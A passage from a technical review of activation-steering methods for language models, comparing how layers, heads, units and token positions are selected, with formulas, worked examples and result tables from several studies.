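| Positive reviews, deepseek-7b | 65.8 | 36.5 | 20.2 | 1.3 |
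| Positive reviews, Llama-8B | 67.5 | 31.8 | 18.5 | 7.0 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Sycophancy, deepseek-7b | 57.0 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 31.5 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 82.2 |

The heads LocUS chose did much better on toxicity and reviews, where the concept has an obvious vocabulary. For sycophancy, they beat the ITI heads only on deepseek-7b. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that the method applies only when a concept involves a difference in words.

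The edits also differed in how much they disturbed the model. On the toxicity task with Mistral-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text (higher means worse prediction) was 7.2 without steering, 8.1 with the ITI heads and 13.0 with the LocUS heads, so part of the LocUS advantage may come from stronger steering. A comparison within LocUS is more informative because it keeps the restriction to word directions and changes only the set of heads. The selected heads beat the full set in eight of nine cases. However, the tests don't include an equal number of randomly chosen heads, so some of this gain may come from concentrating the edit in a few heads.

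A high score also doesn't guarantee that a head writes the intended concept. For sentiment in deepseek-7b, the highest-scoring head had E = 0.11, and the first words chosen for it were "film", "movie" and "shows". This head seems to represent the topic of the reviews more than their sentiment.

### Separation and agreement within a layer

Layer scores usually compare the positive and negative examples in the residual stream. LayerNavigator, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a measure of separation to a measure of agreement. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, give its formula as

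S = D + C

The first term, discriminability, considers only the position of each activation along the steering vector v:

D = B / (B + W)

B is the variance between the two groups and W is the variance within them. If the groups are the same size and their averages are 2 apart, B is 1. D is then 0.5 when W is 1 and falls to 0.2 when W is 4, because the groups overlap more. D relies on the same assumption as probe accuracy.

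The second term, consistency, is the average cosine between v and the difference δᵢ for each pair of examples:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(δᵢ, v)

It is high when most pairs differ in the direction of the average. Robertson and colleagues use agreement alone. Their prompt-boundary alignment compares the differences with each other instead of with their average:

A = average of cos(δᵢ, δⱼ) over all i < j

Each δᵢ is the difference between the activations under two contrasting instructions, measured at the last prompt token. Five pairs of instructions with 100 questions each give 500 differences per layer.

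If three differences in one layer point at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, the angles between them are 10, 10 and 20 degrees. The cosines are 0.98, 0.98 and 0.94, and their mean, A, is 0.97. If the differences in a second layer point at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, the cosines are 0, 0 and −1, and A is −0.33. Scaling each difference to length one and averaging gives a vector of length 0.99 in the first layer and 0.33 in the second. The second average points at 90 degrees, so it is perpendicular to two of the three differences it is supposed to represent.

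Alignment therefore assumes that a single vector steers best at layers where the examples agree on its direction. It ignores the length of the differences and whether later layers respond to that direction. Robertson and colleagues tested this assumption by steering at every fifth layer with three strengths, and found that steering at layers with high alignment was much more likely to produce the concept. They made the steering vectors by averaging activations over the tokens of the replies, which worked better than using the last prompt token. But alignment computed from the replies usually failed to identify the best layers, so the reply activations were not the best ones for choosing where to steer.

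The same recordings help predict which concepts will be hard to steer. Robertson and colleagues divide the average cosine between differences for the same question by the average over all pairs, and call the ratio granularity. A high ratio means the concept's direction changes from question to question. Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, the correlation between granularity and the best steering score was −0.46.

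### The spread of the differences

Nguyen and colleagues propose TopoSteer as an alternative to LayerNavigator. TopoSteer measures how widely the differences spread. It rescales each coordinate of the activations by its mean and standard deviation, then treats each difference as a point.

The total degree-zero persistence of N points is the sum of the distances at which clusters of those points merge. Each point starts as its own cluster. As a distance r grows from zero, two clusters merge once a point in one is within r of a point in the other, until one cluster remains after N − 1 mergers. The sum equals the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of point-to-point links that connects all the points. For points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the mergers happen at r = 1 and r = 2, so the score is 3.

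TopoSteer steers the layers with the longest trees. Moving every point by the same amount does not change the tree's length, so the average difference, which gives the steering direction, does not directly affect the score. It affects the score indirectly through the rescaling, because a larger separation between the groups increases the standard deviations, which shrinks the cloud and lowers the score.

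Nguyen and colleagues also test a version that scales each difference to length one, so that only the directions count. If one layer has differences at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and another has them at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, the tree's length is 0.35 in the first layer and 2.83 in the second. This version of TopoSteer would choose the second layer, while prompt-boundary alignment would choose the first.

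The case for a wide spread is not very clear. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the differences matter more than the separation between the groups, because difference-in-means steering uses their average. But the more the differences vary, the worse their average represents them. They also prove that increasing the variation within the groups while keeping the group averages fixed lengthens the tree and lowers discriminability. The two scores can therefore disagree, but the proof doesn't establish which is better for choosing layers.

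To find out, they steered five models on six personality tasks with yes-or-no questions. About 700 pairs provided the vectors and scores, and 100 other examples served as the test. The table gives the average probability of the wanted answer, in per cent, when each method chose one layer and α was 1:

| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Discriminability only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
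|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

Choosing the layer by discriminability averages 76.5 over the five models, and choosing it at random averages 76.6. So on these tasks, how well a layer separates the two groups barely predicts how well it steers. LayerNavigator averages 77.7, TopoSteer 78.0 and the directions-only version 79.2. Most of the last gain comes from Qwen2.5-3B.

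The experiment also includes edits at two and three layers, which gives 15 comparisons between TopoSteer and LayerNavigator. The directions-only version, which ignores the lengths of the differences, wins ten, ties one and loses four. The standard version wins seven, ties one and loses seven. This counts against an argument that the full extent of the cloud matters.

The choice of layers can greatly affect the result. When steering Qwen2.5-3B for conscientiousness at three layers, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6 per cent. The directions-only version chose layers 33 to 35, near the end of the network, and reached 84.9 per cent.

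Scores computed on the unsteered model may also become inaccurate after the first edit. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried adding layers one at a time, recording new activations and computing new vectors and scores after each edit. For three layers, standard TopoSteer averaged 78.8 this way and 79.4 when it chose all the layers at once, so the extra recordings didn't help.

### Single units

Some methods choose individual coordinates of an activation to edit. *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (Wang, Yang and Peng, 2025) introduces Semantics-Adaptive Dynamic Intervention (SADI), which computes the difference in means, d, and edits the K coordinates where d is largest. This assumes that coordinates with a large difference have a large influence on the behaviour. But activations tend to grow with depth, so ranking by d can favour later layers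 just because their activations are larger.

AUSteer, from Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, avoids this problem by counting only signs:

sᵢ = max(share of pairs with xᵢ⁺ > xᵢ⁻, share of pairs with xᵢ⁺ < xᵢ⁻)

where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the activations of unit i in the positive and negative examples of a pair.

Suppose one unit is higher by 0.1 in the positive example of all ten pairs, while another is higher by 5 in six pairs and lower by 5 in four. The average difference is 0.1 for the first unit and 1 for the second, but their sign scores are 1 and 0.6, so SADI would choose the second unit and AUSteer the first. AUSteer is based on the assumption that consistency matters more than size, so a tiny difference that always has the same sign gets the highest possible score.

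Feng and colleagues compared the two scores on Gemma-2-9B by average accuracy on three common-sense and two arithmetic tasks. The unsteered model got 78.2 per cent. Steering random units gave 79.1, units with the largest differences 83.1, and units with the most consistent signs 84.0. Choosing units by either score was clearly better than choosing them at random, but the two results were only 0.9 percentage points apart.

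They also steered some units one at a time, which is the closest any of these studies comes to an exhaustive test of units. In one attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat, they tried every fourth of its 128 coordinates on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.5 per cent without steering and 73.7 with SADI. Steering coordinate 84 alone gave 74.5, while steering some other coordinates lowered accuracy. Steering a single unit can evidently help, although picking the best of 32 results exaggerates how much. The test also doesn't measure how often the sign score would have found the helpful units.

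Both methods multiply the chosen activations instead of adding a vector. SADI uses x' = x + δx, where δ sets the strength, and AUSteer uses x' = x + γx, where γ is positive if the unit is usually higher in the positive examples and negative otherwise. AUSteer's rule can move negative activations the wrong way. If a unit is −1 in the positive example and −2 in the negative one, γ is positive, and multiplying −2 by 1 + γ moves it further from −1. A method that scores units well can therefore still edit them poorly.

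We also can't use the score to choose which component to edit. Wang and colleagues applied SADI's score and rule to three components of Llama-2-7B-Chat on StoryCloze, a task where the model chooses the right ending for a story. Accuracy was 65.1 per cent without steering, 79.8 per cent when they edited attention heads, 67.6 per cent with MLP units and 56.0 per cent with the residual stream.

### How much search the scores save

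With nine possible strengths, a full sweep of Llama-3.3-70B would cover more than 700 combinations of layer and strength for each concept. None of these studies reports such a sweep for a range of concepts. Robertson and colleagues come closest. They used an optimiser to test 50 combinations for each concept, choosing new ones based on the results so far. Each trial produced 100 replies, which a judge model rated from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence. The steering score was the average of the two ratings.

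Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest prompt-boundary alignment reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95 per cent of a run's best score from 13.7 to 8.2, saving about 550 replies per concept. The best score changed by only 0.16 points on average. In Llama-3.3-70B, where the restriction removes the most layers, the number of trials fell by 43 per cent.

The 15 layers included the best layer for 75 per cent of the combinations of model and concept. Fifteen random layers would include it about a third of the time, so alignment helps predict where to steer. But restricting the choice to these 15 layers noticeably lowered the final score for 8 of the 60 combinations, by up to 10.8 points. For references to the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma-2-2B, the 15 layers included neither of the best layers, 24 and 25. Such failures were more common when alignment at the end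 of the prompt and alignment in the replies peaked at different layers. In these cases, adding the 15 best layers by alignment in the replies reduced the number of failures from eight to four.

A fixed block of layers might have worked as well as alignment. Robertson and colleagues report the best settings they found for each concept, using several methods of making the vector. The best layer falls within layers 28 to 42 for 19 of the 20 concepts in Gemma-3-27B, within layers 11 to 25 for 19 of 20 in Gemma-2-2B, and within layers 24 to 38 for 15 of 20 in Llama-3.3-70B. Together these blocks cover 88 per cent of the combinations of model and concept. One can only choose these blocks after seeing the results, but one could choose a block using a few concepts and test it on others. Alignment would have to beat such a block to justify computing it for every concept.

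Most of the tuning remains after single units are scored. The best number of units for AUSteer ranged from 2 to 100 depending on the model and task, and the best strength from 8 to 100, so Feng and colleagues search over both. But the search can be small. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, tuning on 100 examples gave an average accuracy of 61.0 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent for the full search.

Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, a 2026 method by Nelwan and Wicaksono that steers the model at candidate layers and learns from the results which layers suit each prompt. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3 per cent over the five models and one to three layers, compared with 78.9 for standard TopoSteer. TopoSteer took 8.4 minutes for all six tasks and W2S-Multi took 15.9. The directions-only version of TopoSteer averaged 81.5 over the same settings, but only because of its large lead on Qwen2.5-3B.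 W2S-Multi beat it by 0.9 to 3.5 points on each of the other four models.

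## Do causal tests find better sites?

A causal test changes an activation and measures the effect, unlike statistics from an unsteered model. Some tests measure the model's replies, while others measure its internal activations or the probability of replies that already exist.

### Steering at each layer in turn

The most direct test is a validation search, which steers the model at each candidate layer and keeps the layer that gives the best replies. In the SteeringControl benchmark, Siu and colleagues try every second layer in the middle of the network. For a model with 32 layers and a method with an adjustable strength, that gives about nine layers and seven strengths, so the model answers the validation prompts about 60 times.

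Siu and colleagues also apply their filter for side effects, which allows a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.1 on ordinary instructions. With p as the original model's next-token probabilities and q as the steered model's, the divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)], summed over all tokens y

The filter still allows noticeable changes. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before steering. A change to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.085 and passes, while a change to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 0.18 and fails.

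The filter can also discard good sites. Without it, steering often achieved slightly more of the intended change but also caused larger changes in other behaviours. On one task, making Llama-3.1-8B contradict a supplied text less often, two methods based on principal components did substantially better without the filter.

### Scoring the activations instead of the replies

*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from the same group, is designed to find a refusal direction without generating replies or recognising refusals in text. It was meant to replace an automatic method that looks for typical first tokens such as "I". That method would count "I can do that!" as a refusal and miss one that starts with "Here's why I cannot help".

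COSMIC's candidates are difference-in-means vectors from every layer and from each of the last five prompt tokens, so a model with 32 layers has 160 of them. For each candidate, COSMIC adds the vector while the model reads the negative prompts, and removes the vector's direction while the model reads the positive ones. If the vector represents the concept, the negatives should now produce activations like those of the positives, and the reverse. The score is

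S = cos(ā₊, b̄) + cos(ā, b̄₋)

Here ā and b̄ are the average activations on the negatives and positives without steering, ā₊ is the average on the negatives after the addition, and b̄₋ is the average on the positives after the removal. All four come from the first token of the reply, in the 10 per cent of layers where the two sets of prompts have the least similar activations. The method excludes late layers and candidates that fail a divergence filter, then selects the remaining candidate with the highest score.

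A candidate can get a higher score just because it comes from near the layers where COSMIC measures similarity. In the extreme case, the vector comes from one of those layers and from the same token. Adding the difference in means then moves the negatives' average almost exactly onto the positives' average, and the cosine there is close to 1 even if the edit has no effect on the rest of the network. Excluding late layers reduces this problem but may not remove it.

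Siu and colleagues found COSMIC generally competitive with selection by output tokens, though sometimes worse. They call the 10 per cent rule a heuristic and did not investigate which layers directly cause refusal in the output text. SteeringControl includes COSMIC as an option, but all five of its standard methods use validation search, so the benchmark doesn't show whether COSMIC or validation search finds better layers.

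### Patching one head at a time

A model can have more than a thousand attention heads, so steering each one separately and rating the replies would take far too long. Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues propose, uses probabilities instead of ratings. As in the earlier verse example, the researchers patch one head at a time, rank the heads by the average of log p(verse reply) − log p(prose reply) over 50 pairs of prompts, and steer the top k per cent. The model writes the replies, which are about 128 tokens each, and a judge model checks that they have the right style.

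Suppose the unpatched model gives the verse reply a log-probability of −300 and the prose reply −200, a difference of −100. Patching one head changes them to −290 and −205, a difference of −85. Patching another changes them to −299 and −200, a difference of −99, so the first head ranks higher. Subtracting the unpatched difference would not change the ranking, because it is the same for all heads.

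Even with the better head patched, the prose reply in this example is still far more probable. GCM therefore relies on the effects of single heads adding up when many heads are steered together. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, patching one may have almost no effect.

Attribution patching estimates the same effects with a gradient. If f(z) is the difference in log-probability as a function of the head's activation z, then

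f(z_verse) − f(z_prose) ≈ ∇f(z_prose) · (z_verse − z_prose)

For each pair, two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives the gradient for all heads at once. Fifty pairs therefore need 150 passes, whereas patching 1,000 heads one by one needs 50,000 patched runs.

The preprint by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reverses the last bracket to z_prose − z_verse, which gives the first-order expansion the wrong sign. With a gradient of (0.5, −1) and activations of (1, 2) for prose and (3, 1) for verse, the correct estimate is 2, but the printed formula gives −2, so the most useful heads would rank last. This is probably a misprint, because heads chosen by attribution patching steered about as well as those chosen by activation patching.

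A gradient describes only small changes. If the output barely responds near the prose activation but changes sharply further away, the estimate is close to zero even though the patch has a large effect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways attribution patching misses important components. Attribution patching still did significantly better than the other fast approximations they tested, and their modified version did better still.

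The third causal criterion in GCM, the knockout, sets a head's activation to zero and computes the same difference in log-probability. It measures what the model loses without the head. A head that could produce verse may do nothing while the model reads a prose prompt, in which case a knockout would miss it.

### Five ways of choosing heads

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared the three causal criteria with probes, as in Inference-Time Intervention, and with random selection. They combined each selection method with three steering methods: adding a difference in means, using a vector from a ReFT module, and mean steering, which overwrites the head's activation with α times its average on the contrasting prompts. The three tasks were refusing harmless requests, criticising a haiku that the user loves, and answering in verse.

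For each combination, the experiment covered 12 values of k (1 to 10 per cent, 50 per cent and all heads) and ten strengths on three models, for a total of 16,200 settings. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency.

On Qwen1.5-14B, with refusal as the task and difference in means as the vector, the average success rate was 0.46 for heads chosen by activation patching and 0.20 for heads chosen by probes. The results for SOLAR-10.7B show how much the gap varies:

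| Task and steering method | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockouts | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, difference in means | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Refusal, ReFT | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refusal, mean steering | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy, difference in means | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy, ReFT | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
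| Sycophancy, mean steering | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Verse, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Verse, ReFT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Verse, mean steering | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Average over all three models | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

In Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' full results, activation patching beat probes in 18 of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method, tied in three and lost in six. This is less uniform than their abstract suggests, which says GCM "consistently outperforms" probes when steering a sparse set of heads. Some of the losses are large. For verse with mean steering on Qwen, heads chosen by probes averaged 0.45 and heads chosen by activation patching averaged 0.20. Knockouts did no better overall than choosing heads at random.

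The claim fits difference in means well, since activation patching was significantly better than probes in eight of nine combinations, compared with five of nine for mean steering and three of nine for ReFT. The ranking may transfer less well to mean steering because most of the grid uses strengths much higher than 1. At a strength of 1, mean steering nearly repeats the patch that produced the ranking.

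These rates average over all 120 settings of k and α, including those where k is 100 per cent and all five criteria select the same heads. They therefore mainly measure how well a criterion works across good and bad settings. A user would pick one good setting, where the criteria may rank differently. For verse with mean steering on Qwen, where patching's average is low, attribution patching reached 98 per cent with 7 per cent of the heads and a strength of 9. The published list of best settings covers only the three causal criteria, so it doesn't show whether probes did as well at their best settings.

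The statistical tests also overstate the certainty. Across all combinations, the advantage of activation patching over probes has a p-value of about 10⁻⁴³, but this calculation treats 3,240 pairs of settings as independent evidence. Each task has only 50 prompts, and the same prompts were used to produce the rankings and the vectors.

On prompts from other datasets, the best combinations succeeded 40 to 80 per cent of the time for refusal, 20 to 80 per cent for verse and 10 to 30 per cent for sycophancy. The sycophancy rate may be low because each pair of prompts differs in whether the user loves or hates the haiku, so patching finds heads that carry the user's opinion. A model steered at those heads may criticise the poem because it responds as though the user hated it, which is still sycophancy. On the original prompts, the sycophancy task was also so easy that steering a random 3 per cent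 of heads could succeed every time.

Choosing heads may not be necessary for such tasks. Adding the vectors to all heads at a strength of 1 gave similar success in some models and tasks, although it sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant. This weak steering also barely lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores tended to fall most when heads were chosen by the criteria that found the smallest effective sets. Steering only a few heads therefore doesn't necessarily limit side effects, perhaps because those heads must be steered much more strongly.

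### Learning a multiplier for every site

GCM scores heads separately and then steers them together. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, learn the contribution of all sites at once. Each site s has a multiplier aₛ, and the edit is

hₛ' = (1 + αaₛ)hₛ

With α = 1, a positive aₛ strengthens the activation, a value of −1 removes it and a value below −1 reverses it. A site with aₛ = 0 is unchanged, so training the multipliers also selects the sites. The edit uses no separate vector v because it moves each activation along its own direction. It can amplify or reverse what a component already writes, but it can't add a concept that is absent.

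One of their tasks gives the model a false statement and then a question: "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". Steering with α = 1 should favour the correct answer c, Berlin, and steering with α = −1 should favour the wrong answer w, Paris. Training minimises

L = E + λ_F F + λ_M M

E = max(0, ℓ⁺(w) − ℓ⁺(c) + m) + max(0, ℓ⁻(c) − ℓ⁻(w) + m)

F = KL(p⁺ ‖ p) + KL(p⁻ ‖ p)

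M = Σ |aₛ|, summed over all sites

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the model's logits for each token at α = 1 and α = −1, p⁺ and p⁻ are the corresponding probabilities, and p is the original distribution. E and F are averages over the training prompts.

The effectiveness term E is zero once each answer's logit exceeds the other's by at least the margin m when steering in the direction meant to favour it. If Berlin's logit is 12 and Paris's is 9 at α = 1, the penalty in the first half of E is 0 for a margin of 1 and 2 for a margin of 5. The faithfulness term F penalises changes to the next-token distribution, including the probabilities of the two answers, so it opposes the intended change as well as side effects. The minimality term M pushes multipliers towards zero, which concentrates the edit in fewer places.

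GPT2-XL has 48 layers, and each activation is a vector of 1,600 numbers. With one residual-stream site per token and layer, a 19-token prompt has 19 × 48 = 912 sites, each with one multiplier. Using a separate steering vector at each site would instead require 912 × 1,600 = 1,459,200 parameters.

Stoehr and colleagues trained multipliers and vectors on GPT2-Small with many different weights for the three terms. Their second task asked the model to complete sentences such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to". Among the edits that no other edit beat on both effectiveness and faithfulness, about half were multipliers and half were vectors. The vectors did better on the training prompts but lost much of this advantage on new ones, probably because they have so many parameters.

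When edits were compared on effectiveness and minimality, about 85 per cent of the unbeaten ones were multipliers. The comparison favours multipliers because it counts parameters with an absolute value of at least 0.01. A multiplier has one parameter, while a vector at a single site of GPT2-Small can have 768 that count. The result therefore doesn't show that the multipliers acted at fewer sites.

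When the researchers trained the vectors several times on GPT2-XL, their directions differed each time, but the places where they changed the activation's length most varied less. Those places were also similar to the ones found with the multipliers. At least on this task, the loss determined the site more firmly than it determined the direction.

Each multiplier applies to a fixed token position, so the multipliers only work for prompts of the same length and form. A second version computes each multiplier from the activation and works for prompts of varying length. Both tasks have one-word answers, and there is no comparable evidence for long replies.

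### Where information is carried and where edits work

Anyone who uses these criteria assumes that a component with a large effect in the test is a good place to change the behaviour. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar assumption about facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They edited weights instead of activations, so their results are only indirect evidence about steering.

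They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces it to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original MLP outputs at one token, in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns:

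T = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If the restored probability is 0.462, T is 0.5. The researchers took the highest value over all tokens as the score for each layer.

They then used the editing method ROME to change one MLP weight matrix so that the model would give a false answer. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If causal tracing finds good sites, edits should work better where T is high. Over 652 facts, the correlation between T and success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding T raised this to 94.8 per cent.

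ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for causal tracing to predict. Much of the variance explained by the layer probably comes from failures at the last one. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, for which the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. The tracing effect, T, never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added most when fine-tuning taught the model to give the correct answer despite the noise, which is the editing task most like causal tracing.

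Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. An edit in one layer may then override information from the others. Causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact during an ordinary run, but an edit in a different layer may still change the answer.

GCM's test matches the edit more closely. It patches a head on the prompt that it will later steer, using activations from the target behaviour. This may be why its rankings help with difference-in-means steering, even though causal tracing hardly predicted which weight edits would succeed.

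Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the value of a site also depends on how the edit is made. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and steered it towards truthful answers. With a difference in means, these heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads. The researchers then trained the edits with a preference loss:

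L = (Δ − 1/(2τ))²

Here Δ is the change in preference relative to the original model, as in BiPO, and τ sets how large it should be. Random heads often did as well as the heads chosen by probes when the edits were trained, and both came close to training edits across all heads. Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 random single heads. Five of these did as well, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

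They suggest that the original advantage arose because the probe and the difference in means use the same activations. A head where the two sets of examples overlap gets both a poor probe score and a noisy vector, even if a better vector could steer the model there. The GCM results are consistent with this, since the choice of heads mattered more for difference-in-means vectors than for trained ReFT vectors. On OLMo-2-13B, for example, ReFT vectors for verse averaged 0.43 at random heads and 0.33 at heads chosen by activation patching.

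The heads chosen by probes did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. These are scored by the probability the model gives to answers it didn't write, so a site can score better without making the model's own replies more truthful.

The trained edits were also more flexible than an ordinary steering vector. At each layer they add

(a·o)b

to the combined head outputs o, where training sets both a and b. Wang and Veitch restrict b to the chosen heads, but a can read every head in the layer. An edit at a "single" head can therefore adjust its strength using information from the other 31. A constant vector trained at one random head has no such information, and it might work less well.

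## At which tokens should steering act?

A site includes a token position, so a steering method must specify which tokens are eligible for the edit (those in the prompt, the reply, or both) and whether to edit all of them or only those that meet some condition. A gate is a rule that switches the edit on or off at a given token, or scales it. Constant steering has no gate and makes the same edit at every eligible token.

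### How an edit to the prompt reaches the reply

Steering can change a whole reply without editing any of the reply's tokens, because attention carries information forward from the prompt. Leaving out some rescaling, an attention head computes this vector for token t:

Σᵢ aₜᵢ W_V hᵢ, with aₜᵢ proportional to exp(qₜ · W_K hᵢ)

The sum runs over all tokens i ≤ t, and the weights aₜᵢ add up to one. W_K hᵢ is the key of token i, W_V hᵢ is its value, and qₜ is the query of token t. Adding αv to hᵢ adds αW_V v to the value and multiplies the exponential by exp(αqₜ · W_K v). The edit therefore changes both what token i contributes to later tokens and how much weight that contribution gets.

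Software stores each token's keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token. If an edit acts on a prompt token at the output of layer 10, that token's stored keys and values change from layer 11 onwards, and they stay changed while the model writes its reply.

Bao and colleagues' prompt-only steering vectors use this mechanism. They add αv to the first few and last few tokens of the prompt, in one layer, and make no edits once the model starts generating. Subramani and colleagues had already found that adding a vector at the first token alone could make GPT-2 reproduce a sentence almost perfectly.

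### Which prompt tokens to edit

To compare placements, Bao and colleagues trained separate vectors for each one, using ten concepts per model. The prompts were short, with averages of 21, 17 and 13 tokens for the three models. The table gives the AxBench overall score, with the rating for the concept alone in brackets:

| Edited tokens | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt and reply | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
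| Whole prompt | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |
| First four and last four | 0.69 (0.85) | 0.89 (1.09) | 1.13 (1.30) |

Editing the whole prompt gave the highest concept ratings but the lowest overall scores, probably because it also disturbs the tokens that contain the instruction. Editing two tokens at each end worked best on all three models, and editing four was slightly worse.

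Each figure is the best from a grid of training settings and covers only ten concepts, so a difference of 0.05 could be partly luck. A larger test used 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. In that test, adding vectors at only four prompt tokens beat adding them at every token by 0.02 to 0.04 on the Gemma models and by 0.12 to 0.13 on Qwen, depending on the loss.

### Arithmetic and long prompts

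On tinyGSM8K, the short arithmetic test that Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B mostly failed when steered at every token, restricting the edit to four prompt tokens preserved much more of the accuracy. The prompts contain five worked examples and run to about 1,000 tokens, so Bao and colleagues also used the test to check whether steering still works in long contexts. These are the results for vectors trained with the language-modelling loss:

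| Measure | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unsteered (%) | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Accuracy, every token (%) | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Accuracy, every token at half strength (%) | 33.6 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| Accuracy, four prompt tokens (%) | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Concept rating, every token | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Concept rating, four prompt tokens | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
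| Overall score, every token | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Overall score, four prompt tokens | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

Under both losses, steering every token reduced accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points, while steering only the prompt reduced it by 18 to 29. On the Gemma models, however, the prompt-only vectors also expressed the concept much less in these long contexts, so they may have reduced accuracy less because they steered less. The Qwen results are better evidence because both kinds of vector expressed the concept equally well, yet accuracy was 78 per cent with prompt-only steering and 7 per cent with steering at every token.

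Attention may explain the weaker effect on the Gemma models. Attention weights add up to one, so four edited tokens among 1,000 are likely to get a smaller share of the attention than four among 20. But this doesn't explain why steering still works so well on Qwen.

Halving the strength of a constant vector also protects arithmetic performance, and on the two larger models it did so slightly better than prompt-only steering, but it weakens the steering effect. When the prompt told Qwen to avoid the concept, the overall score was 0.91 for the constant vector at full strength, 0.15 at half strength and 0.71 for the prompt-only vector. The gap might be smaller on ordinary prompts.

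Some of the lost accuracy comes from the grading. When the concept was a programming construct, the model sometimes wrote Python code that would have computed the right answer, and the researchers counted this as wrong. Asking for the concept in the prompt lowered accuracy less than any of the full-strength vectors did, leaving it at 61.0, 88.6 and 93.4 per cent.

### Steering only some prompts

A vector at fixed positions still acts on every prompt, so a refusal vector makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, propose conditional activation steering (CAST), which uses another vector, c, to represent the kind of prompt that should trigger the edit:

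h' = h + f·αv, with f = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, sim is the cosine similarity and θ is a threshold. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6, so the edit acts if θ is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. The similarity is also 0.6 for h = (−3, 4), because this formula ignores the sign of h's component along c. In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply tanh to the projection, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and then compare the result with h.

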